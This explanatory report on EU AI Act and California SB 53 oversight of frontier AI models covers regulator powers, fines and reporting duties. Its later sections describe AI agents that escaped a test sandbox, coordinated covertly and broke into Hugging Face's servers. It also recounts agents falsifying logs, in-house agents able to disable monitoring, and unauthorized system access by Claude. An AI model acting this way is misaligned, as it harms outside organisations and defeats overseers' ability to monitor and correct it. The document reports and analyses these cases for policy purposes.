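California could receive a summary covering the research threshold 49 days after the model crosses it, but only if the company's framework links AI research to a listed harm and the company has assessed that risk. If the company instead filed at the end of June and December, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the first summary to cover the model would arrive after the model's release.

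The AI Office would wait 125 days for the much more detailed Model Report, or up to 146 if the company delayed the full version.

The AI Office might learn of the change earlier if AI research was the company's highest tier for loss of control. The company would then have to add a higher tier in February, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. The AI Office would receive the updated Framework, with an explanation of the change, within five business days of its approval. The forecast in the original Framework might already have led officials to expect the change.

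The February date depends on the company's own decision. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold 118 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed that threshold. If the invented company took as long to decide, it would reach its conclusion on 8 June, a week before release, and its March summary might not mention AI research.

A company with a policy like Anthropic's would publish its own analysis by 12 March, before either regulator received anything about the model's research ability. The policy's 30-day limit for publishing is voluntary and starts only when the company determines that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

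The company could also postpone the release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If the invented company did the same in June, the last three rows of the table would be reduced to the quarterly summary for Cal OES, and staff could still use the model for research.

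## What can the AI Office demand, and what has it demanded so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask a company for documents, test its models and seek changes to them without waiting for the company's next filing, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The AI Act gives some of these powers to the AI Office and others to the Commission as a whole, but the AI Office does most of the work in both cases.

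### Requests for documents and information

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The article does not require the Commission to suspect an infringement first. The AI Office can start an inquiry on its own initiative or when a national authority asks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 162*.

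The AI Office could request much of what companies do not send unprompted, such as the complete results of a model's cyberattack tests, or the yearly review in which a signatory of the Code of Practice records its failures to follow its Framework.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company must provide, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could narrow the questions. The company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Its main protection is that the information must be "necessary" to assess compliance, so it can object that the Commission does not need a particular document.

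### Simple requests and formal decisions

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. That term has a specific meaning in other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Under that act, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a false answer to either, but for failing to answer only if it used a decision. A company can also challenge a decision in court.

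The AI Act does not clearly distinguish a simple request from a decision. Article 91 provides only for a "request", with no separate step for a decision. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, and its wording covers simple requests. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also describes refusal alone as grounds for a fine. But the warning that every request must contain covers only false or incomplete answers, which is closer to the Digital Services Act's simple request.

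In practice, the Commission appears to give companies a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This would give a company extra time but would not protect one that answered the first request misleadingly.

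### Testing the model

*Article 92* (European Commission edition) lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check a provider's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, and need not request documents first.

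The Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that does not provide access.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. To demand access to a model, the Commission must issue a formal decision. The decision specifies the tools, components and conditions of access, and may set a minimum connection speed.

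The Commission's access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and more. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. For example, an interface that blocked every question about malware would be useless for measuring the model's knowledge of malware.

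The Commission can also require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do, if this is needed to keep the evaluation confidential. A company that could read the regulator's test questions in its logs could train its next model to do well on them.

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention searching a company's offices or interviewing its staff. An official who wanted to know why a safety team had abandoned a test would have to ask the company in writing or in a dialogue, and the company's authorised representatives would answer.

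The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict exclusion would be hard to apply because many of the people with experience testing frontier models have worked with the developers.

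A company can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, so an objection alone does not stop the evaluation.

### Mitigation, restriction and recall

Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's EU representative;
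- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these "requests", but they work as orders because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate a model and reduce systemic risks. If a company had never tested its model for dangerous abilities, the Commission could not use that item to require the tests. It could instead fine the company for infringing Article 55, or evaluate the model and then request safeguards. Like the other measures, a restriction or recall must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article sets no specific trigger for it.

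A recall would also do little about internal use, because it takes a model off the market but does not stop the company's staff from using the model to build the next one. An order to reduce risk could in principle cover internal use, for instance by requiring better monitoring of in-house agents, but the Commission would have to evaluate the model first.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product checks, according to the recital that Springlex reproduces. Those rights include being told the reasons for a measure and normally having at least ten working days to respond.

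Under the implementing rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can keep a model off the market on the basis of a "prima facie" infringement, meaning one that appears likely at first sight. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a company might argue that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not provide.

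### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Article 90* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the company and explain the facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel has gathered itself.

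*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all panel members to approve an alert, which means 31 votes on the present panel of 60. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It may close the alert without taking any action.

The panel has no automatic access to confidential evidence. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to request information from a company, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the company answers, only the lead member and the colleagues assigned to the task can read the documents, so most of the panel would vote on an alert without seeing them.

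An alert about automated AI research would therefore probably begin with public evidence, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The panel would also have to show a "concrete" risk, and a general concern that research was moving too fast might not be enough.

### Fines and the company's defence

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

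The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with a measure under Article 93, does not give access to a model, fails to answer a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that hid a failed test when answering a request could therefore be fined for the false answer even if its model turned out to be safe.

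Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions if they agree not to share it with the company.

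When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continued, from the day it stopped. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The length of this period matters for capability assessments because people may discover that a test result was misleading only when they test a later model.

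### Models on sale before August 2025

Article 111 of the Act gives providers more time for older models. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission confirms the 2027 date in its FAQ.

Companies replace their leading models so often that this exception covers few of the most capable ones. But because the Commission can count successive versions as one model, a provider might argue that a much improved version of an older model also has until 2027 to comply.

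### The first requests

Accounts differ on the date of the first requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits his date. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, which probably explains some of the later dates.

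*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. It separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, but she did not say how many or which ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

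Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

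The question about theft is directly relevant to in-house models, because someone could steal a model's weights before launch as well as after. The question about access could help the AI Office judge how much to trust outside evaluations. But in Euractiv's account, Virkkunen did not mention the results of capability tests or the use of models for AI research.

The Commission did not send requests to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The Commission says such "technical compliance dialogues" are its "first tool of choice" and that it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. A company that received no formal request may therefore have answered many of the same questions informally.

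A dialogue can be quicker and franker than a formal request, and engineers can explain a test more easily in a meeting than in a legal reply. But the public cannot see what the AI Office asked or what it learned. The Commission's power to fine a company for a misleading answer in a dialogue is also less clear. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so a company could argue that the clause covers only replies to those requests.

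The August requests are the only known use of the formal powers up to early December 2026. There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way. A fine this early would have been surprising, given the steps that must come before it. On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could use its strongest measure, recalling models, "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

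### Staff and expertise

The unit responsible for using these powers had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request in August. They may have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and replies to requests. An evaluation under Article 92 would need staff who can operate a frontier model and recognise when it is deliberately underperforming.

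Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget appear inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the gap between them is large.

Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his work will include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The scientific panel first met shortly before enforcement began. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

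The AI Office is also studying how outsiders could examine models that only a company's staff use. In January 2027 it will hold an online workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists internal-only models, logs of internal use and incident records among what these evaluators might see. It also asks how they should report findings that a company has redacted. The workshop is about good practice and creates no new duty for companies to admit evaluators.

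### Can the AI Office ask about a model that a company never released?

Article 91 lets the Commission question the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A provider must have placed a model on the market, so a company could refuse to discuss a model it never put on the market. The exclusions for internal use and research would support that refusal.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly, at least for some in-house models. Recital 97 does not make clear whether a model with systemic risk can qualify for the exemption for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer paper, says it cannot. On that reading, a frontier model counts as placed on the market if it is part of a coding agent that the company puts into service, even if only staff use the agent. The paper does not bind the courts,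 but it gives the AI Office a basis for requesting information about such models.

The AI Office also has a less direct way to get information about in-house models, which does not depend on this dispute. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess "compliance of the provider", and the companies with the most advanced in-house models also sell other models. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to grade a product's safety tests. If the grader misses dangerous answers, the test results will be wrong. The AI Office could reasonably ask how the company checked the grader, because otherwise it could not judge whether the company had evaluated the product properly.

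The same reasoning would not justify requesting everything the company knows about the unreleased model. Whether the model could design a biological weapon, for example, has little to do with how well it grades another model's answers. The table shows how far a request might extend in different cases.

| The in-house model | What the AI Office could probably request | The company's likely objection |
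|---|---|---|
| The company plans to sell it in the EU | The estimate of training operations, and on the Commission's reading the risk assessments made so far | The Act excludes development before release |
| It generated training data for a product on sale | How the company used it, and any tests that affect the product | Full test results for the in-house model are unnecessary |
| Staff use it in a coding agent but the company never sells it | Its documentation, if the 2024 paper is right | The company has not placed it on the market |
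| The company built it only for scientific research | Facts showing that the research exclusion applies | The Act does not cover the model at all |
| It belongs to a company that has never sold a model in the EU | Probably nothing, unless its in-house use counts as placing it on the market | The company is not a provider |

The AI Office would find it harder to test an in-house model than to obtain documents about it. Article 91 covers "any additional information", but Article 92 gives access only to the model under evaluation. The implementing rules allow access as deep as an employee's, but only to that model. The AI Office would have to establish that the Act covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before it could run its own tests of that model's AI research ability.

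If a company refused, the Commission could impose a fine, and the company could ask the Court of Justice to cancel it. The Court might then have to decide whether the Act applies to the model. That could take years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

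## What can California do if a summary is missing, thin or false?

California can sue, but it has few other options. Under SB 53, the state can collect a penalty only by winning a civil action, which only the Attorney General can bring. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company without going to court first. SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company or make it answer questions.

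### Penalties and the ban on false statements

In section 22757.15, the California Legislature set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on how serious the violation is. A large frontier developer may have to pay if it:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document that SB 53 requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
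- breaks its own frontier AI framework.

The law does not explain how to count violations. If a company on a quarterly schedule sent no summaries for a year, a court might find four violations, with a maximum penalty of $4 million. It might instead count each assessment the company should have summarised, or treat the whole year as one violation.

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules cover confidential summaries because they are not limited to public statements. The penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large developers, so the state would need another law to penalise a smaller one.

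A true statement can still be misleading. If a model failed three of 40 safety tests and the company wrote only that the model had passed 37, Cal OES might wrongly conclude that there were no failures.

The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. If a safety team reported a wrong result because of a software fault that careful checks had missed, the exemption would probably protect the company. It would be less likely to protect an executive who sincerely called a model safe without reading the test results.

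This exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that honestly forgot to send a summary or misread its own framework could not rely on the exception, although a court might impose a smaller penalty.

### When no summary arrives

To penalise a company for sending nothing, the Attorney General would have to prove that SB 53 covers the company, that it had assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, and that a summary was due. Cal OES can check its portal for a filing but cannot see whether the company made an assessment.

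The state could use the company's framework as evidence. Suppose a company promises in its framework to assess models before any extensive internal use. Staff have used a new model heavily for six months, but Cal OES has received no summary. Either the company assessed the model and failed to report the assessment, or it skipped the assessment and broke its framework. The state could seek a penalty in either case. But if the company promised to assess only models above a capability threshold, it could answer that this model was below the threshold. The state would then need the test results to prove otherwise.

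Officials might learn of the model from the press, an employee or the company itself. They could have learned of Model 2, for example, from Anthropic's public risk report. Cal OES would then have to alert the Attorney General, because the Attorney General does not automatically receive the summaries. SB 53 restricts access to the summaries, but Cal OES should still be able to tell the Attorney General that one is missing.

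### When the summary is two vague paragraphs

A company might write that it has assessed its in-house models, considers the risk acceptable and continues to monitor them. If this is true, the Attorney General would have to argue that such a short summary is not a "compliant document".

That would be difficult, because SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. In effect, the state would be asking a judge to set a standard that neither the Legislature nor Cal OES has written.

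Cal OES would see immediately that the summary was vague and could write to the company for more detail. The company could refuse without breaking SB 53, but the ban on false statements would cover any answer it gave, so even an informal question could be useful.

The company's other documents could also strengthen the state's case. If the company promised in its framework to send Cal OES the results of particular tests, a summary without them would violate the framework. If the company had already published a detailed risk report, it would struggle to argue that security required a vague summary.

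### When the summary leaves out a bad result

Suppose an in-house coding agent switched off its monitoring software in three of 40 tests, and the company told Cal OES only that its safeguards "performed well". The Attorney General could argue that this statement was materially misleading, but would have to prove that the failures happened and were important enough to change an official's view of the risk.

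The company might reply that faulty test software caused the failures, or that engineers had fixed the problem before the filing. Test logs and internal messages could show whether staff believed this at the time. SB 53 does not specify whether the company must prove its good faith or the state must disprove it.

The Attorney General could also argue that a summary that omits the most important bad result is not a compliant document. The good-faith exception would not apply to that claim, but the claim would depend on what "summary" means, which is uncertain.

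It would be easier to prove that a company omitted a particular result than to prove that its overall judgement was false. A poorly supported conclusion, like the one METR criticised in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, can still be correct, and the people who wrote it may believe it.

Cal OES could not detect the omission from the summary alone. An accident, an outside evaluator or an employee's report might reveal it.

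SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, without having to show that the violation is dangerous. If a dismissed employee proves that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

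SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a missing result. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. A product engineer with no safety role would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 refers to employees, so it does not clearly protect contractors or people at outside testing firms.

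Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee used this channel to warn that a summary omitted a failed test, the company's leaders would find it harder to claim they had acted in good faith.

### What the Attorney General can demand

The Attorney General can demand documents before suing, but SB 53 does not provide this power, so it must come from other California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

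According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It alleges that OpenAI's answers consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI describes its dealings with the Attorney General as constructive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

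Subpoenas therefore partly make up for Cal OES's lack of powers. The Attorney General could use one to seek the full assessment behind a summary, along with test records and internal emails. But a company may resist or respond slowly, and officials who obtain the documents still cannot test the model themselves. The OpenAI investigation also followed a widely reported cyberattack, whereas a misleading summary might give the Attorney General no reason to investigate.

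### The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. According to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

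The Midas Project argued that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

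OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. But the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

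A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had explained its existing promise or changed it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework but requires it to follow the version in force. The state would also have to show that the promise in the Preparedness Framework was part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI now uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its SB 53 framework.

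The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a penalty. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a wider pattern in which companies' commitments "give way" when they conflict with releasing a model.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. SB 53 does not require a company to publish a system card for a model it uses only in-house, so outsiders might have no card to compare with the framework if the company broke a similar promise about that model.

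### California's suit against OpenAI

The 16 November suit followed a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The penalties that Xinhua lists are those of the Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state could still, in principle, use a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

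Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. According to Boone, the complaint also mentions OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address this kind of risk. If OpenAI had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, the assessment should also have appeared in a summary to Cal OES.

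OpenAI has not conceded the state's claims. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower penalty per violation, but it gives the state other remedies:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
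|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Specific failures to file, report or follow a framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Other remedies the state can seek | None in the penalty section | Orders to stop the conduct, repayment of money and surrender of profits |

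If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would be enough to reach $1 million. The state also would not have to link OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. These differences may explain why the state chose the law it did.

Private groups are trying to use the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups ask for a court order, not penalties. Private groups might also try to use an SB 53 violation as evidence of an unlawful practice. A company would object that only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, but the groups could answer that a court order is not a penalty and that SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under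 other laws.

### How much a violation could cost

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to €600 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, California would have to prove 600 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to match that.

A penalty that small is unlikely to deter a large company by itself. A public trial could do the company more harm, particularly if the evidence showed that it had misled the state about a dangerous model. But the prospect of a trial would deter the company only if it expected the state to discover the problem, which is least likely when a summary omits a bad result.

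### Limits from federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if the Pentagon hired a company to test an in-house model for secret work and the contract prohibited the company from sharing the results, the company could leave them out of its summary. It would still have to report assessments that the contract did not cover.

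Cal OES can let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, but only for the duties in section 22757.13. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 22757.12, so a developer could not use such a rule to avoid it.

Congress could override much more of SB 53. In November 2025 it considered a provision in the annual defence bill that would have preempted state laws on AI risks. Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out of the final bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal SB 53, so the task force would have to persuade a judge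 that the law was invalid. California was still planning to strengthen SB 53 in November 2026.

Companies can bring constitutional challenges too. xAI has sued to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. As Sokhansanj explains, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling speech. A developer could make similar arguments against SB 53. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against internal-use summaries, because Cal OES must keep them confidential and the developer largely decides what to include. The free-speech argument might be stronger against the framework, which SB 53 requires developers to write and publish.

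## Did regulators learn of the 2026 AI agent incidents through these duties?

As far as the public record shows, regulators mostly did not learn of the incidents through these duties. California learned from the companies' public statements that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The European Commission has confirmed receiving one incident report from OpenAI but will not say when it arrived. That report does not concern the best-known case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

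### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. No person had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

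METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
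| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 8–13 July | Agents build a new message board and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
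| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it. A developer with a duty to report incidents can tell a regulator about one only after noticing it.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

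| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt, even if OpenAI did lose control |
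| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the fourth kind can apply without actual harm, but an incident must meet several conditions to qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and find it "far from clear" that OpenAI had to report.

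The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, but METR has since found that they had. Agents looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of what they did, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Falsifying these records makes monitoring harder, because a company also uses them to see what its agents have done. That is true even if, as OpenAI could argue, the agents were trying to fool the software they thought was grading them rather than the company's monitoring.

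The next condition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition is arguably met. Besides, the agents first exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, when no evaluation was under way.

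Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they see as far short of an incident that kills dozens of people or costs $1 billion. The state could answer that this condition concerns what an incident reveals about future risk, so the harm in this case matters less. It could also quote OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI could accept all that and still deny that the attack made a catastrophe on SB 53's scale materially more likely.

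### Why officials disagree about the threshold

At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the thresholds as she understood them: model size, company spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also describes the reporting duty only in terms of deaths, injuries and damage.

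Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every cyber incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why the fourth definition did not cover this incident.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office has since been more cautious than Cal OES. In December, when she introduced a bill to widen incident reporting, her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) called it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year had met the threshold. The page does not give a reason, but the fourth definition is the only one that leaves much room for doubt. No court has interpreted that definition, and the Attorney General's suit over the attack relies on other laws.

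The other incidents disclosed that summer are easier to classify. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's witness at the hearing said Claude had not broken out of its test environment. An outside partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and the targets had names very similar to those in the exercise. None of the four definitions would apply without injury, massive damage or deception of Anthropic. One of the models involved was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving less powerful models.

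### Would a report have reached California sooner?

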